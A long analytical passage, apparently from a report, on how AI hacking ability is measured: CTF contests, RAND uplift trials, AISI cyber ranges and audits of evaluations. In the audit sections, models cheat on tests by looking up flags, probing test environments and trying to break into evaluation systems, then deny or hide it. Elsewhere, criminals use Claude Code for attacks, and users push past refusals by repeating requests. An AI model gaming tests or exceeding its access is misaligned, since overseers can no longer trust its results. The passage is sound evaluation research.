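By late 2025, AI could also compete in contests like those where Claude had solved nothing in April. Palisade entered GPT-5 in one of the year's hardest events. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that it finished 25th, directly behind the team ranked third in the world and directly ahead of the team ranked seventh. World-class teams sometimes do badly in a single event, so the result doesn't put GPT-5 among the ten best teams, but its performance was far above any high-school standard.

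Hack The Box ran the largest comparison, NeuroGrid, in November 2025, with 36 tasks over 72 hours. The best human team solved all 36 tasks and the best AI team solved 32. Every AI team failed on the same three tasks. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) restated this result in August 2026, when it was nine months old and several newer generations of models had come out.

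The AI teams at NeuroGrid also had people supervising them, so the contest compared human teams with human–AI teams. The teams chose which side to compete on, although Hack The Box calls the comparison controlled. People who know how to connect an agent to a hacking platform may already be better hackers than the average entrant.

Hack The Box reports that AI teams had a solve rate 3.2 times that of human teams. Among teams that completed at least one task, it reports solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human teams, a ratio of about 1.7. The second ratio is lower partly because it excludes teams that solved nothing, which made up 54% of the human teams that tried a task and about 27% of the AI teams.

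The averaging method can also inflate the 3.2. Hack The Box calculates a ratio for each task and then averages the ratios so that popular tasks don't dominate, but this gives great weight to tasks that hardly anyone solved. Suppose AI teams solve one task 50% of the time and human teams solve it 40% of the time, and the rates on another task are 2% and 0.4%. The ratios are 1.25 and 5, which average 3.1. Over both tasks, the AI teams solve 26% and the human teams 20%, a ratio of only 1.3.

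Among the top 5% of teams on each side, the ratio was 1.69 and AI teams were about four times as fast on the tasks they solved, so in late 2025 AI mainly saved time for the best entrants.

The 2026 contests are less useful for comparing people with AI because the two increasingly compete on the same team. In Hack The Box's competition for companies that year, teams registered 93 accounts for AI agents, and 17 of the top 25 teams had at least one, according to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*. Fifteen teams solved every task, up from three in 2025. Hack The Box cautions that the tasks and the entrants changed too, and that strong teams may have been the first to adopt agents. The agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of the flags, but that figure excludes any flags that people found with AI's help and submitted themselves.

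At picoCTF 2026, the top 50 teams all solved every challenge, so only finishing times separated them. The fastest finished in under eight hours. Claude had solved 32 of 41 challenges the year before, a result that would have placed a team well outside the top 50 in 2026. Kearns and colleagues think AI help probably explains the perfect scores. If so, a model's rank against "humans" in 2026 could fall even while the model improves.

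Contests in which an AI competes as a separate entrant still produce mixed results. The South Korean journalist 유 (2026) reports in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* that an "AI hacker" placed 18th in the general division of the Codegate final in Seoul in July 2026, and that observers still rated human strategy and judgement higher on complex problems. One entrant's rank is weak evidence of what the best models could do that month, for the same reason as Palisade's 5 out of 62.

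### RAND's trial with novices

Contests attract people who already like hacking. Assessing the risk from everyone else requires an estimate of uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with AI help than the same kind of person achieves without it. AISI commissioned the research organisation RAND to measure uplift. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial.

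The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants, some novices and others with technical backgrounds. Half, chosen at random, could use AI and the other half could not, so skilled people couldn't choose the AI side, as they may have done at NeuroGrid. Participants used the models as chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours to work through three "attack chains", sequences of tasks that together make up a complete attack on a practice system.

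On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Among participants who completed a task, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. Aguirre and colleagues reported that these estimates were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly have produced them.

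A statistically insignificant result in a trial of this size doesn't show that the chatbots were useless. If 40 novices had AI, 40 did not, and about half of them completed the chain, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about 22 points either way. An uplift of 18 points would be important in practice, but this trial could easily have missed it. On the harder chains, if nearly everyone in both groups fails, the trial can show that AI help wasn't enough, but not whether it brought people closer to success.

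There are some signs that it did. Novices gained the most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding", in which the AI supplied basic skills, or perhaps just the motivation to continue.

The models' safeguards were also on. Half of the participants with AI got at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times to get an answer. The trial therefore measured what people could get from the public products, which is the right measure for estimating misuse by ordinary customers. But leaving the safeguards on is another form of underelicitation if the aim is to judge how dangerous the underlying models are.

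### The same tasks with Claude Code

RAND then gave the tasks to an agent, Claude Code, running two newer Anthropic models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). It solved every task, including the harder ones, which even participants with technical backgrounds had almost never finished in eight hours with the chatbots of August 2025. Each task took the agent less than an hour, and the total cost was under $20. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck.

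In one case a model found and used the progress a different model had already made on the target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as showing that attackers could build on each other's unfinished break-ins. It also means that the researchers hadn't fully reset the target between runs, so the time and cost recorded for that run are too low, though a difference of a few dollars hardly affects the conclusion.

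The second study had a more important limitation, which is that it included no novices. RAND's researchers ran the agent themselves and inferred from the simplicity of their prompts that anyone able to install Claude Code could have done the same. That is plausible, but a novice might not notice a stuck process or might misdescribe the goal. The targets were also passive, with nobody watching the network, and Sperisen and colleagues recommend that future tests include active defenders.

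### A better model or a better way to use it?

RAND's second study used better models than the first, an agent instead of chatbots, and researchers instead of novices, so comparing the two studies can't show which change mattered most. RAND would have had to test other combinations, such as the 2025 models running in Claude Code or the 2026 models answering novices' questions in a chat window.

The first combination would have been easy to arrange. Claude Code had solved 19 of 20 tasks in AI vs. Humans six months before the trial began. An attacker in September 2025 had no reason to use only a chatbot, so the trial may have understated the risk even at the time.

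A university contest offers some evidence on how much results depend on the way a model is used. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) observed 41 people who had a chat assistant during a 24-hour CTF, and ran autonomous agents on the same 17 new challenges. The 12 agents combined four harnesses with three Claude models. The best one scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place, and cost $96.32 to run.

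After reading the participants' 2,299 chat messages, Tang and colleagues concluded that the people were often a bigger obstacle than the models. Novices left out technical details or kept repeating a request in the hope of a better answer, and many participants came away trusting AI less. The agents avoided these problems because they wrote their own prompts and ran their own commands. The comparison isn't exact, because the chat assistant offered a range of models and some participants may have chosen weaker ones. But if RAND's novices had the same difficulties, replacing the chat window with an agent would have removed a major obstacle.

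The choice of harness mattered only when the model was good enough. The four harnesses produced very different scores with the strongest Claude model, and those that planned far ahead and handled interactive programs well did best. All four did about equally badly with weaker models, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo had gained almost nothing from Naptime. So how much an agent would have helped RAND's participants in 2025 depends on whether that year's models were good enough for the harder chains.

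## Simulated company networks and recorded attacks

Claude Code took less than an hour on each task that RAND gave it. Breaking into a company can take skilled people days or weeks, because they have to get through many machines without knowing in advance which ones matter. Cyber ranges imitate this work on simulated networks. Recorded crimes involve real victims, but investigators learn only of the crimes that somebody detects.

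### What a range tests that a puzzle does not

A CTF usually gives the solver the file or machine that contains the flag. In a range, the model starts on one machine and has to find out what else is on the network and what is worth attacking. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of such tests, covers the stages after a first break-in: exploring the network from inside, gaining higher privileges, using stolen logins and moving from machine to machine. The agent also has to keep track of what it has learned, because a login found in the first hour may not be useful until the tenth.

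Small errors matter much more in a long attack, so an agent that recovers from its errors can outperform a more accurate one that doesn't. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If a single mistake ends the attack, the agent completes it with probability 0.95^32, or about 19%. If the agent can notice each mistake and retry that step once with the same chance of success, it completes the attack about 92% of the time. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time but can't retry completes it only about 72% of the time.

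According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models often do well on single tasks but fail when they have to put the tasks in order, follow a branching plan or repair problems they caused themselves. Irregular concludes that single-task tests underestimate the risk. That seems backwards, because those tests don't measure these failures and so make models look more capable than they are.

### The Last Ones

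AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. AISI left a weak route through the network for the models to find.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Most of that lead came from the three complete runs, since the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. One possible explanation is that Mythos Preview only sometimes got past a difficult stretch near the middle.

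The models had up to 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the limit AISI uses for its time horizons. They made more progress with larger budgets, and Mythos Preview was still improving at the limit. AISI ran two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, only up to 10 million tokens, so its results don't show how far they would have got with the full budget.

Mythos Preview failed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI found that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range. When an agent fails early in a chain, the test doesn't measure its ability on the later steps, so this failure isn't evidence that the model is bad at attacking industrial equipment.

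By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, Mythos Preview's rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement. If its two versions were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much by chance about one time in five. The successes on Cooling Tower are better evidence of improvement. AISI notes that its estimates can change considerably with a later version of the same model, as OpenAI's did with the final version of o1-preview.

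These ranges had no defenders and few defensive tools, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. In May, AISI still cautioned that its evidence didn't show how models would perform "against defended enterprise systems" (quoted in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*).

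### Zero Energy

AISI then built a harder target called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. The network has separate sections for the business, its management and its research. Automated protection software runs on its machines, and this time AISI did not deliberately plant a way in.

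The models started on a machine connected to the network, without a login, and had to gain administrator control of the research section. AISI gave them this goal and nothing else. These are the results from December 2026, as reported by Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026):

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
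|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in a row are good evidence of reliability, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would do this only about one time in 20.

Both Astra models did what AISI calls "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses about how the network's services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges.

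This result depended on a large token budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, which corresponds to about 22 million tokens if the price per token was the same. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the model would probably have failed nearly every run.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are therefore hard to interpret. Thesis9 reports AISI's caution that the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Sol averaged 94% on single network-attack challenges, which are shorter, and GPT-6 Astra averaged 100%. On the full network the gap was much larger, with no successes for Sol and eleven out of eleven for Astra. Accumulating errors could explain the larger gap, though the Astra models' ability to invent new techniques probably mattered too.

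### What made Zero Energy easier than a real company

AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't measure what an ordinary customer could do with the public versions. OpenAI restricts the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra to approved security users and monitors how they use it.

A mistake in the settings also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines at the network's edge, which AISI had not intended. Real networks contain such mistakes too, and finding one takes some skill. But because of the error, Zero Energy mainly tested what the models could do once inside the network. AISI plans to test the two stages separately in the next version, with one starting point outside the network and one inside.

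AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one for login secrets, because they worked badly on the simulated machines. The software also lacked the latest security updates. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud services or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search through.

The most important omission from Zero Energy was a security team to watch the network and respond to alarms, although the protection software could react automatically. A model that worked for 15 hours on a real network would have to avoid notice for much of that time. Zero Energy tested this skill least, and Irregular found almost no progress on it. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

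Irregular also reports that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict AISI's eleven successes on a hardened network and OpenAI's finding that the model could take over a hardened operating system. But "hardened" has no fixed meaning, and Irregular's targets may have been tougher, or its testers may have given the model less time or a worse harness. Reporting that a model can't beat hardened targets is of little use without describing the targets and how hard the testers tried.

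AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling". According to Zorz, AISI expects that a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve on the result.

### How long the ranges lasted

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and meant it to stay difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer", but he didn't say how much longer. As Thesis9 points out, news coverage that contrasted the five months with the five hours GPT-6.2 Astra took was comparing building a network with breaking into one, not human attackers with AI.

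AISI reported that Mythos Preview couldn't complete Cooling Tower, then reported about a month later that a newer version could. In April AISI had already predicted that ranges without defences would soon no longer tell the best models apart. Zero Energy, its hardened range, separated the Astra models from GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two Astra models differed on it only in time and cost.

The consulting firm Booz Allen had a similar experience with a test that includes an attack on a simulated network. *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) reports that one model got full marks when the firm published the test, and a second did so less than a week later. Booz Allen expected all models to do so within six months. Like InterCode-CTF, which was out of date by the end of 2024, a hard range can be outdated almost as soon as it is finished.

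### Attackers who used Claude

Anthropic looks for people who misuse its models and publishes some of the cases. In the best-known case from 2025, a single criminal used Claude Code to steal data and extort its owners. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including hospitals, government bodies and emergency services. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000. Claude Code searched for weak targets, collected passwords, moved through the victims' networks and helped decide how much to demand.

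The case is much better evidence that one attacker can now do the work of a team than for Anthropic's conclusion that people with few technical skills have used AI for operations that would once have required years of training. This criminal does not look like a beginner, because they ran Claude Code on Kali Linux and gave it a file with their preferred methods and a system for choosing targets. Claude still made many of the decisions, though, so the person may have known less than the file suggests.

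Another case in the same publication is more relevant to whether AI can make up for missing skills. North Korean workers had lied to get remote jobs at technology companies and earn money for the regime. Anthropic found that they seemed unable to do basic technical tasks, or even to communicate professionally, without Claude's help. If so, AI had replaced the training that earlier workers in the scheme needed. But most of their work was ordinary programming, such as building web pages, so the case doesn't show that AI can turn a beginner into a hacker.

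In November 2025, Anthropic described a more advanced operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed it with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations and used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the work of breaking in. The attackers were professionals who still did the remaining 10–20% themselves, and that may be the part a beginner can't do.

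The methods have spread since then. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, has a section headed "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Anthropic found attackers in every class it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, using the operating model of the Chinese campaign. Anyone can now download free software that reproduces much of the necessary harness. In 2025 an evaluator could argue that few criminals had the engineering skill to elicit a model's full ability, but that argument is weaker if criminals can use someone else's engineering.

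The attackers in Anthropic's examples vary widely in skill. A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, and its AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for large data thefts, used AI agents for nearly all the work of breaking into a software company and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers. Another affiliate ran ten cloud servers that searched 1.8 million phone apps for passwords left in their code, but carelessly exposed the address of one of the servers it used.

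### What the cases can show about beginners

It is hard to tell from these descriptions how much any of the attackers knew. Investigators usually infer skill from the quality of the work, but Anthropic warns that an attack's sophistication no longer indicates who is behind it. The affiliate with the ten servers could be a capable engineer who was careless about hiding, or a novice for whom Claude designed everything. A third attacker claimed to have earned $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies by legitimately reporting flaws, which suggests experience unless AI found those flaws too.

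The cases also lack a control group, which RAND's trial had, so it is unclear how similar criminals would have done without AI. Anthropic instead tries to judge uplift from the speed, scale and depth of an attack.

The cases also can't show how common such attacks are. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel ones and that they "aren't typical misuse". It can only investigate what its own systems detect, which excludes attackers who use other companies' models or run an open model on their own computers. Careless beginners may be easier to detect than professionals, so they could be overrepresented among the accounts Anthropic bans. But a beginner's failed attack makes an uninteresting case study, so the published cases would tend to leave out the least capable users.

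The cyberattacks all used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more capable Mythos and Fable models. This makes the cases more worrying as evidence about capability, because the attackers caused this damage without the models that set the records on cyber ranges.

### Government findings

Governments see victims of attacks carried out with any model, so their findings are a useful check on the AI companies' accounts. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, experts had still not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). The NCSC's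 head, Richard Horne, nevertheless expected a sharp increase in incidents because, he said, AI lets attackers find and use long-tolerated weaknesses on a far larger scale. He denied that AI had invented new forms of attack.

Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, with reports from several sectors. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attributes this to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The total number of attacks may not have risen, because some criminals may have switched to AI for attacks they would have made anyway.

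The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that their tools gave them no capability a typical attacker would otherwise lack. On this evidence, AI has mainly let existing attackers work faster and at lower cost. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks, and thinks it unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally. The NCSC's statements don't establish whether beginners have also started carrying out attacks, since a beginner who runs the same software against the same old weaknesses would look much like any other attacker.

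### Old flaws and simple methods

Many criminals need far less skill than Zero Energy requires. Sanabria, who writes about defending computer systems, argues that real attacks are much simpler than most CTF challenges because criminals want easy money. Flaws that have been public for years still work well enough that most criminals have no reason to ask a model for new ones. AI agents also use easy methods when they are available. Martin reports that during security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

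If Sanabria is right, a rise in puzzle scores may have little immediate effect on crime, but a model also doesn't need an expert's score to be useful to a criminal. An agent that could do high-school puzzles in 2024 may already have had enough technical skill for some simple attacks, but not the ability to work through a long series of them without help.

Sceptics have also pointed out, as Epoch AI notes, that GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed its release. The absence of a catastrophe counts against the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence about what the model can do, because safeguards, slow adoption by criminals and the continued success of old methods could each explain it.

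In AISI's November figures, the median cost of a complete break-in was $168. That is unlikely to discourage attackers, though Sanabria had suggested in September that even a five-figure sum could. AISI's result came from a model with its safeguards off, which criminals can't simply buy access to. But they can download GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model whose safeguards users can remove. By Sanabria's reading of Booz Allen's charts, GLM-5.2 could already occasionally complete the firm's simulated network attack in September.

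## Audits for leaked answers and cheating

Underelicitation makes scores too low, but scores can also be too high. CTF scoring depends only on whether the submitted flag is correct, so a model can get full credit without doing the hacking the puzzle was meant to test.

### Four sources of inflated scores

A model may have memorised the flag in training. Palisade checked for this kind of contamination by asking its agent for flags alone. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a likely case from InterCode-CTF. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine, but it wrote that the challenge was "well-known" and gave the correct flag.

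A model with internet access may find the answer during the test. Published solutions to old puzzles, called write-ups, often include the flag. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, treats this separately from memorisation and points out that a model can look up the solution to a puzzle that came out after its training ended.

A model may also cheat inside the test environment, for example by searching its own machine for the answer or attacking the software that runs the test. CAISI discovered that agents had found one flag that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

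Finally, the task may have an easy solution that its author overlooked, like the function that let models crash some of Naptime's test programs. CAISI found this problem in its private version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents have to exploit publicly known flaws. Some models overwhelmed the target server with data instead of using the flaw. NIST reports that models succeeded through such shortcuts in at least 4.8% of the logs. Even GPT-4o found one, so a model doesn't have to be very strong to find them.

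### Dreadnode's experiment

The security firm Dreadnode tested how often models cheat and whether telling them not to helps. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models the 23 medium-difficulty tasks from Cybench, along with a command line and web search tools. Each model tried each task once under each of three prompts. The baseline prompt didn't mention cheating. The standard prompt told the model to exploit the actual vulnerability and not to look for the flag or solution online or in the test's own files. The severe prompt listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure.

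An AI judge and a pattern-matching program checked all 1,518 traces, or records of what an agent did, and a person resolved the remaining disagreements. Kouremetis and colleagues then excluded 23 traces from one model that had mostly stopped without trying.

| Prompt | Pass rate | Solve rate (passes with no sign of cheating) | Share of passes with cheating | Share of tasks with a cheating attempt |
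|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 41.5% | 26.1% | 37.1% | 33.0% |
| Standard | 42.2% | 36.0% | 14.7% | 18.6% |
| Severe | 36.6% | 34.4% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

With the baseline prompt, 21 of the 22 models cheated, and 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating. Models searched the web in 161 of the 167 tasks with a cheating attempt.

"Cheating" is a harsh word for this, since the baseline prompt left models free to use the search tools they had been given. The definition also covers any search that names the puzzle or its competition, so a model that found nothing useful and then solved the puzzle honestly would still count as cheating. So 37.1% of passes are suspect, but the share that depended on cheating may be smaller.

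The 26.1% solve rate probably underestimates what the models could do, because many that looked up an answer could evidently have worked it out. When the standard prompt ruled out lookups, the solve rate rose by about ten points and the pass rate hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks with the baseline prompt, only 8 of them cleanly, and 20 with the standard prompt, all cleanly. Kouremetis and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's baseline score as inflated fivefold, because only 2 of its 10 passes were clean. With the standard prompt, it had 9 clean passes. They estimate that chance alone can change a model's result by about four tasks, which is less than either model's increase in clean passes.

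The severe prompt reduced cheating further, but eight models still had at least one cheated pass. The number of tasks with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, while the number in which a model probed the test environment rose from 15 to 20. In seven cases, a model mentioned the rule before breaking it. The severe prompt may also have hindered legitimate solutions. Opus 4.8's clean passes fell from 20 to 14, possibly because the prompt forbade reading flag files directly, which is often the last step of a legitimate solution.

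### Why earlier audits found less

CAISI searched its old Cybench logs in late 2025 and found successful cheating in 0.3% of them. In April 2026 the Meerkat study, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench traces (3.4%), according to Kouremetis and colleagues.

These percentages have different denominators. CAISI's 0.3% is a share of all logs, including failures, while Dreadnode's 37.1% and Meerkat's figure are shares of successful traces only. As a share of all logs, Dreadnode's baseline figure is 78 of 506, or 15%, which is still about fifty times CAISI's. Among successful traces, Dreadnode's figure is about eleven times Meerkat's.

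The definitions probably explain much of the gap. CAISI counted a case only if a human reviewer confirmed that the model had succeeded by cheating, while Dreadnode counted any pass in which the model had searched for the puzzle by name. CAISI also found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. Every model it checked for flag guessing had tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench task, but guessing never worked.

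Dreadnode's agents also had purpose-built search tools, whereas the agents in CAISI's logs fetched web pages through the command line or Python. CAISI's logs came from older models, too. In those logs, only GPT-5 and o3, which CAISI describes as more recent and more capable, used published answers to solve Cybench tasks. GPT-5 did so three times and o3 once. The choice of tasks may matter as well, since CAISI used all 40 Cybench tasks, including easy ones that a model has little reason to look up.

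Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' rules against cheating may already have suppressed it. That can't explain CAISI's low figure, because CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says its old Cybench prompt didn't forbid looking up flags or walkthroughs. Applying CAISI's definition of cheating to Dreadnode's traces would show how much of the gap between their figures comes from the definition.

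### AISI's rates

AISI published its own analysis in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. All five models in the analysis tried it. The rates come from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*:

| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt |
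|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These figures count attempts, whether or not they worked, and AISI calls them lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed some. They fall roughly within the range that Dreadnode found when its prompts forbade cheating (8.5% to 18.6%), which makes sense because AISI's tasks also have rules. The models also tried to cheat in similar ways, by searching for solutions online, attacking systems other than the target, and probing the evaluation software for answers.

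AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results and, to the best of its knowledge, none includes a successful cheat. A 14% rate of attempted cheating therefore doesn't mean that AISI's scores are 14% too high.

In the most extreme attempt, the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. AISI had misconfigured the task, which made it impossible to solve. The DeepSeek model that wrote down a "well-known" flag had also been unable to do its task properly. Broken tasks can therefore make scores too low or too high, because a model that doesn't cheat fails them and one that does may pass.

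Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well. The models in AISI's experiments didn't consistently admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning isn't a reliable way to detect cheating either. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40%.

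Auditors therefore have to examine what the agent did, and simple automated checks aren't enough. Milner and colleagues tried a keyword check on the command that first revealed each flag. The check was triggered by 28% of the flags that came from a real attack and 29% of those with no supporting evidence, so it was practically useless. Dreadnode's AI judge worked well on short traces but missed cheating in traces longer than 100 messages. Larger token budgets will produce more of these.

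### Exposed flags and memorised flags

Milner and colleagues traced the origin of 1,056 correct flags that six models had found in puzzles from four benchmarks, including InterCode-CTF and Cybench. The agent had obtained 72.9% of them by carrying out an attack. For another 10.9%, the model had worked out the flag in its reasoning, and human reviewers accepted the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support.

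Most of the unsupported flags (151) were exposed in the task environment, and only 17 came from memory or an outside source. Dreadnode found mostly web searches, perhaps because its agents had search tools, whereas D-CIPHER, the harness Milner and colleagues used, has none in its original form.

When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for executed attacks, InterCode-CTF scores fell by about 30 points on average, the largest drop of the four benchmarks. Subtracting 30 points from Palisade's 95% would be a mistake, because the strict rule rejects every answer that a model works out in its reasoning, even though this is a valid way to decode shifted letters. Milner and colleagues also acknowledge that on trivial challenges a real solution can look like a shortcut. In some beginners' puzzles, finding the flag in a file's readable text is the whole exercise. The drop mostly confirms that InterCode-CTF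 involves little breaking into systems.

The evidence on memorisation is mixed. *AICrypto* (2025), a benchmark of cryptography tasks, includes 85 CTF challenges with official solutions online and 65 without. Models did no better on those with official solutions, and tended to do worse. This is some evidence against large-scale memorisation, but the challenges with official solutions may have been harder, and competitors may have published unofficial write-ups for the other 65.

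By contrast, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) found in *CTFusion* that three models solved 14.4% of a set of puzzles from 2017 to 2023, but only 6.3% of new puzzles in live contests. The competitions were about equally difficult by one rough measure, but Lee and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of memorisation from that of difficulty. Models also scored roughly 30–50% lower on the CTF set that OpenAI rebuilt in July 2025, but the same doubt applies because its tasks were both newer and harder.

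### How to score a run that involved cheating

Test results can depend heavily on how detected cheating is scored. METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon on software tasks as about 11 hours when it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these a robust measurement.

Counting cheating as failure is METR's standard method and the safest way to avoid giving undeserved credit. But it can greatly underestimate a model's ability. Opus 4.8 went from 8 clean passes to 20 when the prompt changed. Discarding runs with cheating removes the tasks on which the model cheats most, which in METR's case included several of the most informative long tasks. Closing the shortcut and running the task again is better, although it takes more work.

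### Does a looked-up solution count?

A model that copies a flag from a write-up hasn't shown that it can do cryptography or find a weakness on its own, which is the kind of ability the high-school claim is about. OpenAI therefore reported only results obtained without browsing when it tested o3 and o4-mini on its CTFs.

A ban on lookups can be unrealistic when a test is used to assess risk. Lee and colleagues point out that human competitors normally begin by searching for relevant techniques and similar cases. Criminals can search too, and the NCSC found that the AI-assisted attacks it saw in autumn 2026 used weaknesses that were already known. An agent that looks up a known flaw and adapts the published method to break into a system is dangerous even if it invents nothing new.

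An agent that looks up an attack shows hacking ability only if it then carries the attack out. Finding a published flag is no use to a criminal, because the data criminals want, such as a company's customer records, isn't published in a write-up. In one of Milner and colleagues' Cybench examples, Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target, found the organisers' write-up and took the flag from it. The write-up explained the attack, but the model never performed any of the steps on the target. If it had, that would have been good evidence that it could exploit a documented flaw, though not that it could discover one.

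CAISI's stricter rule for its CVE-Bench tests lets a model download the target's source code, as human researchers do, but not look up exploit code or detailed analyses of the flaw. The rule makes sense for measuring whether a model can develop an attack itself, but it would understate the danger to a company that hasn't installed last year's security updates.

### More capability and more cheating from the same harness

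Lee and colleagues added web search to D-CIPHER and prompted it to begin each puzzle with a search. Its success rate on the old puzzles rose from 12.6% to 24.1%, or from 68 to 130 solutions across three models and 180 puzzles. The logs contained 71 cases of cheating, including 63 in which the agent had copied the flag directly. An evaluator who hadn't read the logs could easily have mistaken the higher success rate for strong evidence that the original harness had underelicited the models.

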